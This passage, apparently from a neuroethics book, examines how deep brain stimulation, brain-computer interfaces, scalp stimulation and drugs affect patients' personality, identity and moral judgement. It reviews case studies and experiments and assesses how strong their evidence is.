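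The purpose of the treatment matters too. Psychiatrists who treat OCD or depression mean to change how the patient thinks and feels, while surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease want to improve movement, and a change of character is usually a side effect. Parkinson's patients whose character changes are therefore more like Ana, who wanted patience and unexpectedly lost her ambition.

A healthy person would at least have an earlier self for comparison, which many psychiatric patients lack. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed a man they call Adrian, who had lived with OCD since he was 13. He said that without it he would have become "a totally different person". His illness began before adulthood, so he had no earlier adult self for DBS to restore.

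### A clear mind or a body that moves

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors changed the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled these symptoms without impairing his judgement.

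The patient could go to a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or to a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well. When he was not being stimulated, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the ward. They then had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he had wished.

While his judgement was clear, he chose a treatment that would impair it. This was an exercise of cognitive liberty, although his disease had left him only bad options. His case also shows why doctors cannot simply ask a patient whether he is happy with his implant. If they had asked him only while he was manic, they would have relied on judgement that the implant's current had impaired.

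Philosophers disagree about what the choice meant. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) notes that Felicitas Kraemer interpreted it mainly in terms of authenticity and Walter Glannon in terms of autonomy. Richter objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony. The objection is fair, since the man may have felt more himself when manic, or he may only have wanted to walk.

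The case is also extreme. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that the range between too little and too much stimulation narrowed as his disease progressed, so the dilemma came from the illness as well as the device. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review by Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), reports that mania after DBS is often temporary and that doctors can usually manage it by adjusting the settings.

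In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose routinely asking DBS patients about important treatment decisions twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. In their invented example, Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She is legally competent both times, so an ordinary test of competence would not reveal the difference.

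If Ruth gave the same answer with her stimulator on and off, Meier and D'Sa would treat her preference as unaffected by the stimulation. If her answers differed, somebody would still have to decide which one to follow, and "off" is not always the better state. Margaret, another of their invented patients, has seizures when her stimulator is off, which prevent her from weighing information. Switching the stimulator off also does not return the brain to its state before surgery. The effects of the current can take a few hours to fade, the electrodes leave scars, and the tissue may undergo small long-term changes. Comparing the two answers therefore shows what the current is doing now, but not everything the implant has done since the operation.

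### What Parkinson's patients and their relatives notice

Few patients face such a stark choice. The debate about subtler changes grew out of three interview studies of Parkinson's patients in the early 2000s. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) quotes one patient as saying "I do not feel like myself anymore". Others in these studies said they felt like a robot or an "electric doll".

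The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and several colleagues later interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients with DBS and described two kinds of estrangement: deteriorative, in which the patient feels she has lost control, and restorative, in which she feels newly capable, sometimes more capable than she really is. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports that in this earlier study, patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged afterwards. But all 17 gave their interviews after surgery, so they were describing their earlier feelings from memory, and the link may partly reflect how they had come to describe what happened.

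In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues (2015) gave 40 patients personality questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients' own answers showed less persistence after surgery and less self-transcendence, a sense of being part of something larger than oneself. Their relatives reported that the patients acted with less forethought, a change the patients themselves did not report.

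Perhaps the relatives were right and the patients could not see their own impulsiveness, because the stimulation had also made them less reflective. De Haan and colleagues compare this possibility to a drunk person who sees nothing wrong with being drunk. But relatives also have their own reasons for noticing a change. A husband who no longer needs help, for example, may start making plans without asking. The statistical evidence is also modest. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one relatives reported would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 (P = 0.027), and the researchers compared scores on several scales, which made a chance finding more likely. The patients had also reduced their Parkinson's medication over the same three months.

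Comparing DBS patients with people who have no electrodes helps to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) covers 17 DBS patients and 15 patients with a pump that delivers the Parkinson's drug levodopa into the gut. Looking back, 12 of the 17 DBS patients thought they had become less outgoing, and 11 thought they had become less conscientious. But 10 of the 15 pump patients also thought they had become less conscientious, which brain stimulation can't explain. Ageing, the disease and the drug are all possible causes.

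The comparison is rough, because the DBS patients had typically had their treatment for four years and the pump patients for only six months. Relatives saw the patients much as the patients saw themselves, unlike in Pham and colleagues' study. Eleven of the DBS patients said they had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and distress, and relatives said this of 14. Since everyone answered from memory, patients and relatives may have settled on a shared account over the years.

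Patients also attribute changes in their personality and behaviour to the illness. Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, interviewed 19 Swiss patients and 17 family caregivers. They found that side effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) may affect both, but that Parkinson's symptoms and drug side effects also affect them greatly. Some Parkinson's drugs can cause hallucinations or make people unable to control their impulses. Patients sometimes choose DBS to escape those effects, so the implant may restore control that a drug had taken away.

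The best evidence that the current itself can change behaviour comes from patients whose behaviour changes with the stimulator's settings. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors discovered that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, which a disease that progresses over years could hardly explain. They eventually controlled the behaviour with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic. The case proves that stimulation can undermine self-control, but we can't estimate from one patient how often this happens.

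### Becoming oneself after OCD

The OCD patients described their experience much more positively. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 of them between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as people, and one felt less herself overall. One woman, Lea, said that her compulsions used to be "in charge" and that she was now "a bit in charge again". For her, the stimulation increased the control that cognitive liberty is meant to protect.

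Most participants described changes in their behavior, not their values. Some who had sat silently at parties now talked, and others who had hidden their annoyance now showed it. Their convictions and interests mostly stayed the same. Even Adrian, who switched from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash, had always liked music. If the pattern held more widely, it would partly answer the worry that implants take away control, since a person who acts more freely on her old values has gained control over her life.

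However, a person can feel that a change is their own without liking it. One participant, Janet, lost friends because she spoke her mind, and became less interested in other people, which she disliked. She also found it too hard to concentrate on a magazine, let alone a book. She still thought that this was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Frankfurt's test would be hard to apply to Janet, because it depends on endorsement and she recognised a trait as hers without approving of it.

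Other changes felt alien. One woman's sex drive rose so much that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her, having the desires. After her therapist changed the settings, she said "now it's me again". She was also the participant who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was unlike her.

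Twelve participants wondered how to tell whether a change was really theirs. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before their OCD began, though this was difficult for those who became ill as children. Others relied on the relatives who had known them longest. Adrian noticed that he now did things his father used to do, and concluded that he was becoming the person he would have been without the illness. These are sensible ways to look for evidence, but none is decisive, since a resemblance to one's father, for instance, can be a coincidence.

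Adrian estimated that he had lost 95% of his compulsions and was delighted with his new openness. His wife was glad that he had fewer compulsions, but said, "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops, did not notice when he annoyed people, and told friends at length about DBS research without asking about their lives. When the doctors tried other DBS settings, the compulsions came back at once.

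Neither Adrian's satisfaction nor his wife's embarrassment shows whether his judgement is sound. She had never known him without OCD. Still, her account includes information he could not give, because people who don't notice others' irritation can't easily report that they missed it. It would be wrong to let her decide how he should be, but a doctor could reasonably ask her what she has seen.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that the important question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. Asking patients this respects them, but their answers are a poor guide when stimulation itself produces the feeling of liberation, as in mania. The three also point to a more practical loss of control. People can stop taking a pill at once or ignore a therapist's advice, but DBS patients depend largely on a doctor to change the settings. The woman with the unwanted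 sex drive regained her sense of herself because her therapist listened and another setting worked.

The figure of 13 out of 18 does not show how most patients feel, because the researchers deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and therapists recommended some because they expressed themselves well. Patients at the hospital also received cognitive behavioural therapy along with the stimulation, and recovery by any means might have made them more confident. Only one participant noticed no change of any kind, and that person's OCD had hardly improved, so DBS may be unable to relieve OCD without changing the person in some way.

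### Before and after treatment for depression

Studies that interview patients both before and after surgery rely less on patients' memories of what they used to be like. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients and five caregivers before the operation, and all but one of the patients again at least nine months after stimulation began. One man, whom the study calls Christopher, had worried that he might come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. Afterwards he said that he was the man he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver also recognised the old Christopher, but found him "just a little bit more self-centred" and attributed this to his long illness.

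The others' experiences were more mixed. One woman saw only "little sparks" of her former self. Another woman's caregiver recalled that she had at times experimented with the DBS, become manic and acted out of character. Another caregiver could no longer remember what the patient had really been like, and did not blame the implant for this. After decades of depression, even the people closest to a patient may have no clear idea of the person treatment is supposed to restore.

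Some of the improvement may also come from hope and attention. De Haan and colleagues describe a trial in which patients with severe depression received either real or sham stimulation for 16 weeks. Three of the 15 patients who received real stimulation improved substantially, as did two of the 14 who received the sham. Another trial found a difference between real and sham stimulation. Patients in the study by Thomson and colleagues went through a blinded phase of active and inactive settings, but by the second interview they knew their stimulators were on. Their accounts are good evidence of what recovery felt like but weaker evidence that the current caused it.

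Every patient also had trouble recharging the device. One needed two or three hours every second night and feared that charging would take priority over the rest of her life. Before the operation, she had asked, "Who's going to maintain me when these doctors retire?" A patient can be content with all of the current's effects on her mind and still worry that its benefits depend on other people.

### An implant that only gives warnings

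In an Australian trial, surgeons gave 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy a brain-computer interface (BCI) that recorded brain activity but, unlike DBS, did not alter it. Software trained on each patient's patterns used signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain to estimate when a seizure was likely. A handheld device warned the patient with lights or sounds, so that she could take medication or go somewhere safe.

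Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four felt more confident or more in control. One of them, Patient 1, said he could "push on and do what I wanted to do", and did not think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the device's warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had had seizures since she was 16 but had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and had coped partly by pretending the illness did not exist. The device made this impossible because, in her words, "it was always beeping and always red". She said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial. She had previously felt strange only during seizures, but with the implant she felt strange all the time.

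Patient 3 saw and heard her implant's warnings and could question them. The implant sent no current into her brain, but the warnings still disrupted her self-image more than DBS disrupted that of most of the OCD patients. An influence that leaves a person's reasoning intact can do serious harm, and a ban on altering the brain would not have protected her.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, until more is known, doctors may decline to give such implants to people who already struggle to accept their illness as part of their self-image. One bad experience is a weak basis for this policy. The policy would deny the device to people who might do as well as Patient 1, and it would treat a patient's way of coping as a reason to take a choice away from her. Patient 3's case better supports their other recommendation, to prepare patients carefully for what may happen, and it also supports letting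 patients silence the warnings.

Patient 6 grew so attached to the implant that she no longer considered it a device. At first it was "like an alien", but then "it was me, it became me". She felt that she had found herself and could do anything. Gilbert and colleagues class this as restorative estrangement, because she may have had a distorted idea of her own abilities. But some of her confidence was reasonable. She mentioned baking and showering safely, and warnings before seizures do make those activities safer. The researchers accept that interviews cannot show whether such feelings were accurate.

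The researchers count only Patients 3 and 6 as having had a change in their sense of self. *Narrative Devices* (2020) argues that this view of how a device can affect identity is too narrow, and emphasises the role of information. On a narrative account, someone who learns to plan her days around a forecast might tell a different story about her life without feeling that she has become another person. The criticism is plausible, but it makes identity effects harder to disprove, because Patient 1's denial that he had changed would not rule one out. Nine of the people with implants did not give interviews, so nobody can say whether most users were more like Patient 1 or Patient 3.

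### Who decides when an implant comes out

Patient R, who had to give up her seizure-predicting implant against her wishes, said she had lost something that "could never be replaced". She may be the same woman as Patient 6, whose account is very similar, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Her case is one reason Zhao and Lin want doctors to ask for consent again before removing an implant, even if the patient validly agreed to the removal before surgery.

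They think removing a BCI takes away more than a tool when it connects directly to the brain, the user has come to depend on it, and she experiences it as part of how she acts. They see this as different from a serious illness or childbirth, which may also be transformative, and do not argue that an agreement lapses whenever an experience changes someone.

In an interview study of nine people who used brain-computer interfaces, one woman who controlled a robotic arm stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". Other users blamed themselves, not the machine, when it made a mistake. But people also speak this way about things that are clearly separate from them. A driver may say "he hit me" when another car has hit hers. Speaking this way is evidence of skilled use and attachment, but further evidence of dependence is needed to justify cancelling an agreement.

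Zhao and Lin argue that a participant's promise about removal should not usually bind her if she is competent and changes her mind, even though researchers relied on it when they planned the trial. They compare the promise to an advance directive, a written statement of a patient's future treatment wishes, which doctors do not usually enforce against a competent patient who has changed her mind. Their rule would not have released the Dutch Parkinson's patient from his decision, because his doctors considered him incompetent in the manic state he had chosen. A later preference carries more weight when it comes from experience, but less when the device has damaged the patient's ability to form it.

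Besides repeated consent, they propose that an ethics committee follow participants after the operation, and that participants be able to withdraw from a study without having the implant removed. At present, participants who leave a trial because they want to stop providing data may also lose the device. Zhao and Lin point out that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a reimbursable price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, while there may be no corresponding arrangement for keeping one. That could make removal the default even if nobody intended it.

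The proposal makes two demands, and the second is harder to meet. The first is that patients can refuse to have an implant removed. A competent patient can refuse an operation, and that should include a removal she once agreed to. The second is that the implant be kept working, which requires someone to supply software, repairs and medical care, possibly for decades. Patient R would have gained little from keeping an implant that no longer predicted seizures. Anyone who runs a trial could reduce the problem by paying for long-term support in advance, or by telling volunteers plainly that there will be none. Such a warning would at least make their consent better informed.

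### The dispute over DBS and personality

Gilbert's interviews helped to establish the idea of estrangement after DBS, but he is also a leading critic of how others have used such findings. He, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that the ethical debate had gone beyond the clinical evidence. In Pugh's summary of their critique, writers relied on limited data and often speculated about how common personality changes are and whether DBS causes them. Some also cited the same few studies as proof of altered personality when the patients had described trouble readjusting to ordinary life. For example, a man who has been disabled for 20 years may find it hard to adjust to being well because his family now expects more of him.

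*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) supports the complaint about data. It reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other texts without new data, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 reported original quantitative data. The imbalance is partly a result of the search, which included only publications that discussed ethics and would have missed a clinical trial that measured personality but didn't discuss ethics. But Sremic and colleagues, who looked at psychological outcomes more broadly, also describe the effects on personality and identity as "less well understood" than those on thinking and mood. They add that caregivers often notice impulsiveness and altered self-esteem more clearly than patients do.

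The critique does not show that personality stays the same, and Gilbert and his co-authors still consider these effects a critical ethical concern. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS, while her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. Her case is closer than most to the fear that an implant might alter what a person believes. But it is a single case study, and people also change their politics and religion without surgery, especially when their lives have just improved.

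In *I Am Who I Am*, Baylis (2013) argues that the claim that DBS threatens personal identity is false, misdirected or trivially true. People's identities change throughout life, in response to illness and marriage as well as surgery, so a change in a patient does not show that she has lost her identity. Baylis makes an exception for patients who can no longer contribute meaningfully to the story of their own lives, such as those who develop pathological gambling. De Haan and colleagues object that this flexible idea of identity gives doctors too little guidance when a patient and her husband explain the same change differently. If any coherent story is acceptable, "this is a side effect" and "this is who I am" are equally good explanations, but only the first gives doctors a reason to adjust the stimulator.

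Robyn Bluhm and colleagues, whose argument Pugh also reports, suggest that dramatic cases such as mania raise a different kind of problem from the one most DBS patients face. Philosophers have tended to treat the two as differing only in severity. The difference affects what a doctor should do. A manic patient may need new settings even if he is delighted with the current ones, because his judgement is impaired. Someone who starts speaking up after decades of OCD may only need time to decide whether she likes the change.

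## Experiments with drugs and brain stimulation

Experimenters decide at random which volunteers get a real drug or electrical current and which get a fake one. This lets them separate its effects from those of illness, recovery and hope, which patients who describe life with an implant can't easily do. Most of the volunteers are also healthy, so the results bear more directly on enhancement. However, the experiments usually last a few hours and rely on short stories or games played for small sums.

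### Pulses, currents and placebos

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to produce a magnetic field, which sets off small electric currents in the brain tissue beneath. Some patterns of pulses make nerve cells fire, while others temporarily disrupt their normal firing. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) applies a weak current through the scalp. This current does not make a resting cell fire, but researchers usually assume that it makes cells near the positive electrode a little more likely to fire and cells near the negative electrode a little less likely.

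Volunteers who feel a device working on their heads may answer differently because they expect to, so researchers compare real stimulation with a sham. In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016), the sham current rose to full strength over seven seconds and then stopped, so everyone felt the same itching at the start. TMS is harder to fake because the coil clicks and taps the scalp, so researchers often give real pulses to a part of the brain they don't expect to matter. Drug experiments use a placebo for the same purpose. The best trials are double-blind, meaning neither the volunteers nor the staff who test them know who got the drug.

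### Judging a failed attempt to harm

In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) used transcranial magnetic stimulation to disrupt a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe and intend. Volunteers judged actions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible) in stories like one in which a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she is unharmed. Most people condemn the man because he was willing to let her be hurt. In one experiment, volunteers had 25 minutes of stimulation before judging the stories, and in the other they had a half-second burst during each judgement. In both experiments, they rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible than when the pulses went to a control region.

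Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, said in MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the stimulation does not completely reverse judgements but "just biases them". The volunteers seem to have given less weight to what the man was thinking and more to how things turned out. Someone could do that and still believe attempted murder is wrong. The pulses therefore disrupted an ability people need to apply their values, which is different from giving them new values.

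Only eight people took part in the first experiment and twelve in the second, according to Soutschek and Mattes (2025) in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*. Their meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, includes 381 people whose moral judgements researchers tested during or after stimulation of the temporo-parietal junction. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). At that size, a random person from the stimulated group would score higher than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stimulation had no effect. *Disruption on right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation affects moral judgment* (2021) also reports an effect from stimulating this region.

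The studies disagree, however, about which judgements change. Leloup and colleagues compare two earlier tDCS experiments. In one, a current meant to suppress the region made failed attempts to harm seem more acceptable, as Young and colleagues had found. In the other, a suppressing current had no effect, but a stimulating current made people more lenient about accidents. In Leloup and colleagues' own experiments, only judgements of accidents changed. A weak suppressing current seemed to make people slightly harsher, though the result was only marginally significant. A stronger one made them clearly more lenient. But the researchers had also switched from asking about blame to asking about punishment, so the strength of the current may not explain the reversal. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists another TMS experiment, in which disrupting the same region made people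 less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but only in some kinds of dilemma.

There is good evidence that stimulating this region can affect moral judgement, but nobody can yet reliably choose a current that will make judgements more lenient or harsher.

### Paying to spare someone pain

Drugs have produced larger and more consistent effects. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Normal Human Variation* recounts that the volunteers became less willing to approve of directly killing or harming one person to save a larger number. For example, they considered a dilemma in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The experiment can't show whether the drug improved their judgement,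 because no experiment can settle whether pushing him is wrong. John Harris, who also opposed Persson and Savulescu's proposal for compulsory moral enhancement, doubted that such drugs improve moral behaviour at all.

People's answers about hypothetical killings are a poor guide to what they do, so *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) used real money and pain. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock for each volunteer until it was mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but in half of the choices a stranger in another room would get the shocks. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. In the first study, 89 people took either citalopram or a placebo. In the second, 86 took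 either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises the level of dopamine, another chemical messenger.

The researchers described each person's choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for people's special dislike of losses, it is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better or worse the person finds the more profitable option. The number κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 cares only about the money, and someone with a κ close to 1 will give up a great deal to avoid a single shock. The two options are equally attractive when the payment per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so raising κ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises a person's price by more than half. The researchers estimated one κ for shocks to the volunteer and another for shocks to the stranger.

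People given a placebo in the citalopram study acted as if a shock to themselves cost them 35 pence and a shock to the stranger cost them 44 pence. On citalopram these amounts rose to 60 and 73 pence, and people chose on average 35 fewer shocks for the stranger over the whole task. The drug increased their aversion to their own pain just as much, so it did not make them more selfless. Levodopa made people about as willing to hurt the stranger as themselves, which led them to choose about ten more shocks for the stranger. The levodopa result is weaker, because a difference that large would appear by chance about 4 times in 100 if the drug had no effect, and because the study could not rule out that citalopram has a similar effect.

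The volunteers could not tell whether they had taken a drug or a placebo. Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt, and small changes in mood did not explain citalopram's effect. People can only endorse or reject a change they know about, so tests based on whether they feel estranged from their motives would detect nothing here. The volunteers had at least agreed to take a drug that might affect them, unlike the customer whose barista secretly puts an antidepressant in his coffee. If it acted like citalopram, he might be more reluctant to hurt people that afternoon without suspecting the cause.

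Crockett led both the 2010 and the 2015 research, so the agreement between them is not an independent replication. Each volunteer took only one dose, and Crockett and colleagues caution that the drugs probably affect patients differently. The results do not show that taking antidepressants every day changes the moral values of the millions of people who do so.

### Sharing money under threat of punishment

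Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, tested whether an electric current applied to the brain can make people follow a rule of fairness. Each player received money and decided how much to pass to an anonymous partner. According to Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms*, players gave away 10–25% when the partner could not punish them for being unfair, and 40–50% when the partner could. The researchers then applied tDCS to the right side of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. When punishment was possible, a stimulating current increased what players gave by 33.5%, so someone who would have given 30 units out of 100 would give about 40. A suppressing current reduced what players gave by 22.7%.

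Without the threat of punishment, the currents had the opposite effects. Ruff told Scientific American that the stimulation "does not make them 'better people'" but makes their behaviour more sensitive to whether someone can punish them. It did not change participants' beliefs about what fairness required, according to the summary reproduced by MindBlog (2013). Even if a device left people's values unchanged, making them respond more strongly to threats would still be a reason for concern, because it would be useful to an employer or a state that was already coercing them.

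The finding may not hold up. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?*, a meta-analysis, combines 37 studies that stimulated this part of the brain while people played games for real money. Before any correction for journals' preference for positive results, the combined data suggest that stimulating the region makes people less selfish and suppressing it makes them more so. The analysis found strong evidence that this preference had distorted the record, and after correction the evidence favoured no effect over some effect by about four to one. An average over many games could hide opposite effects like those Ruff and colleagues reported, but the effect also disappeared in games about returning favours and punishing unfairness, where it had looked strongest.

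Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues (2021), however, found in an earlier meta-analysis, *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, that stimulating currents made people slightly more generous or cooperative (0.27 standard deviations), and they saw little sign of publication bias. They included other brain regions but only tDCS studies, so both analyses could be right about the studies they covered. A ratio of four to one in favour of no effect is also far from proof that there is none, but it makes a 33.5% increase from one experiment a poor estimate of how a current would affect anyone else.

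Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Gross, Emmerling and colleagues, 2018) points out that in such games researchers can't tell whether a player is following a rule or being kind, since both lead the player to hand over money.

### From a game to a lasting belief

None of these experiments followed the volunteers long enough to show a lasting change in what they valued. *Cultivating conscience* quotes the complaint that the circumstances of such research have been "largely contrived", so it is unclear how the results apply to real life. The people whom advocates of moral enhancement most want to change are also the least studied. In *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation*, Camara, Sergiou and colleagues (2026) found only one study of psychopathic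 individuals, in which stimulation had no effect.

A few researchers have looked for changes in belief as well as behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, report that tDCS changed people's beliefs about how much members of a group should contribute, although Ruff and colleagues had found no such change in their game. *Alteration of Political Belief by Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* is closer to what people usually fear from brain devices. Volunteers received a weak current while they took in political advertising, and their answers became more conservative whatever their previous politics. The researchers had predicted a different result, which makes this one interesting but also more likely to be a fluke. The experiment would need to be repeated, with a follow-up weeks later, before anyone could say that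 a current had changed someone's politics.

Studies of psychedelics provide better evidence of lasting change. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues published a survey of people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies. Afterwards, they were less likely to believe that only physical things exist, and most of the changes were still there six months later. A small trial of psilocybin in patients with depression found a shift in the same direction. But the people at the ceremonies had chosen to attend and were among like-minded people, and the more suggestible among them changed their beliefs more. They had a powerful experience and drew conclusions from it, much as a religious convert might. Unlike the volunteers on citalopram, they knew that something had happened to them and could ask themselves whether to trust it.

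Future devices may go beyond the small effects of today's scalp currents. Focused ultrasound, for example, uses sound waves to reach deep parts of the brain that magnetic coils and scalp electrodes cannot target precisely.

### An urge to move

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations so that they can test what each area does before cutting near it. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues directly stimulated the brains of seven patients during such operations. When the current reached part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt "an urge to move", a phrase that *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* quotes. With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move a limb or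 their mouth, but they firmly denied having moved.

A later experiment supports the second finding. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients performed a hand movement during surgery and said how it was going. Stimulating either of two brain areas stopped the hand, but patients failed to notice that they had stopped only when the stimulated area was the premotor cortex. So an electric current can make people wrong about whether they are acting.

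The urge to move is the more troubling result for cognitive liberty, because the patients felt that they themselves wanted to move. But wanting to move a hand is much simpler than deciding to leave a job. The patients had no reason to move and no plan that moving would serve. Like Judith, whose manipulators implant only a desire to punch a friend, they could still consider whether to act on the desire.

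Nobody has reliably produced the urge to move from outside the skull. In a paper on illusory movement, researchers report that volunteers felt no movement when TMS was applied to the parietal cortex. In most cases they had targeted a slightly different place from Desmurget's team, and the stimulation lasted half a second instead of four seconds. They also note that a tumour in one of Desmurget's patients might have reorganised the brain nearby. Desmurget's experiment on a few surgical patients shows that a current can cause a feeling of intention, but not how easily it would do so in a healthy person.

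### A mouse that responds to a missing image

Experiments on mice have come closest to writing a perception into a brain. Rafael Yuste, who leads the neurorights campaign, published the best-known one with several colleagues in 2019. They taught thirsty mice to lick a spout when they saw one pattern of stripes and to hold back when they saw another. The researchers had genetically altered the mice's nerve cells to glow when active and to fire when hit by a laser.

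*Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* explains the method. The researchers recorded which cells in the visual part of the brain were active together when a mouse did the task correctly, and worked out which of these cells could set off the rest of the group. Activating those cells with light improved the mice's performance. When the screen showed nothing, activating as few as two cells could make a mouse lick as if the right stripes had appeared. Other teams have influenced trained behaviour by activating 10 to 30 cells at once.

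In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers activated cells in a mouse's brain that respond to lines at the same angle, and recorded the activity in other areas. They used a computer program trained to recognise the activity that real images produce to test whether the artificial activity resembled it. The signals that reached other areas were similar to those from an image, although the mouse was not looking at one.

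This experiment is still far from putting a belief into a person. The researchers had to alter the mouse's cells and see into its brain, and they could replay a pattern only because they had first watched the mouse produce it. They didn't teach the mouse anything with the laser. Its lick also does not prove that it saw stripes, since the light might have triggered the trained response without causing any visual experience.

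A belief is also harder to locate in the brain than a pattern of stripes. Someone who believes that her employer is dishonest will read his emails differently, keep copies of her contract and warn her friends. To implant that belief, a scientist would have to change how she responds in all these situations, and nobody knows what pattern of brain activity would do that. A false perception would leave her more control, because she could look again or ask someone else whether the stripes were there. She would lose that protection if the device also affected how she judged what she saw.

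### More effort, worse thinking

Most people who take enhancement drugs want to think better, not to change their values. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested 40 healthy adults on three popular "smart drugs": methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Everyone took each drug and a placebo once, in random order and at least a week apart, without knowing which was which.

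The volunteers then saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable selection that stayed under a weight limit. Always adding the item with the best value for its weight often leads to a poor solution, so people have to search systematically. Bowman and colleagues chose the task because many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery route, are hard in the same way.

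People found the best solution about half of the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But the drugs slightly reduced the average value of the knapsacks. On methylphenidate, people spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than on placebo and moved items in or out about six more times. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, while modafinil's effects on time and moves were too small to distinguish from chance. On all three drugs, each move added less value than on placebo. People who had gained more than average per move on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

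Part of the fall in value per move may come from how the researchers measured it. Someone who keeps rearranging a knapsack that is already nearly full of good items will gain little from each extra move, even if she is thinking as well as before. But the first full knapsack people packed on the drugs also shared fewer items with the best possible one, and extra moves at the end can't explain that. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people search less systematically. Their volunteers took a single, fairly high dose and had no experience of the drugs, so regular users might do better. The result does not apply to people who take these drugs for an attention disorder.

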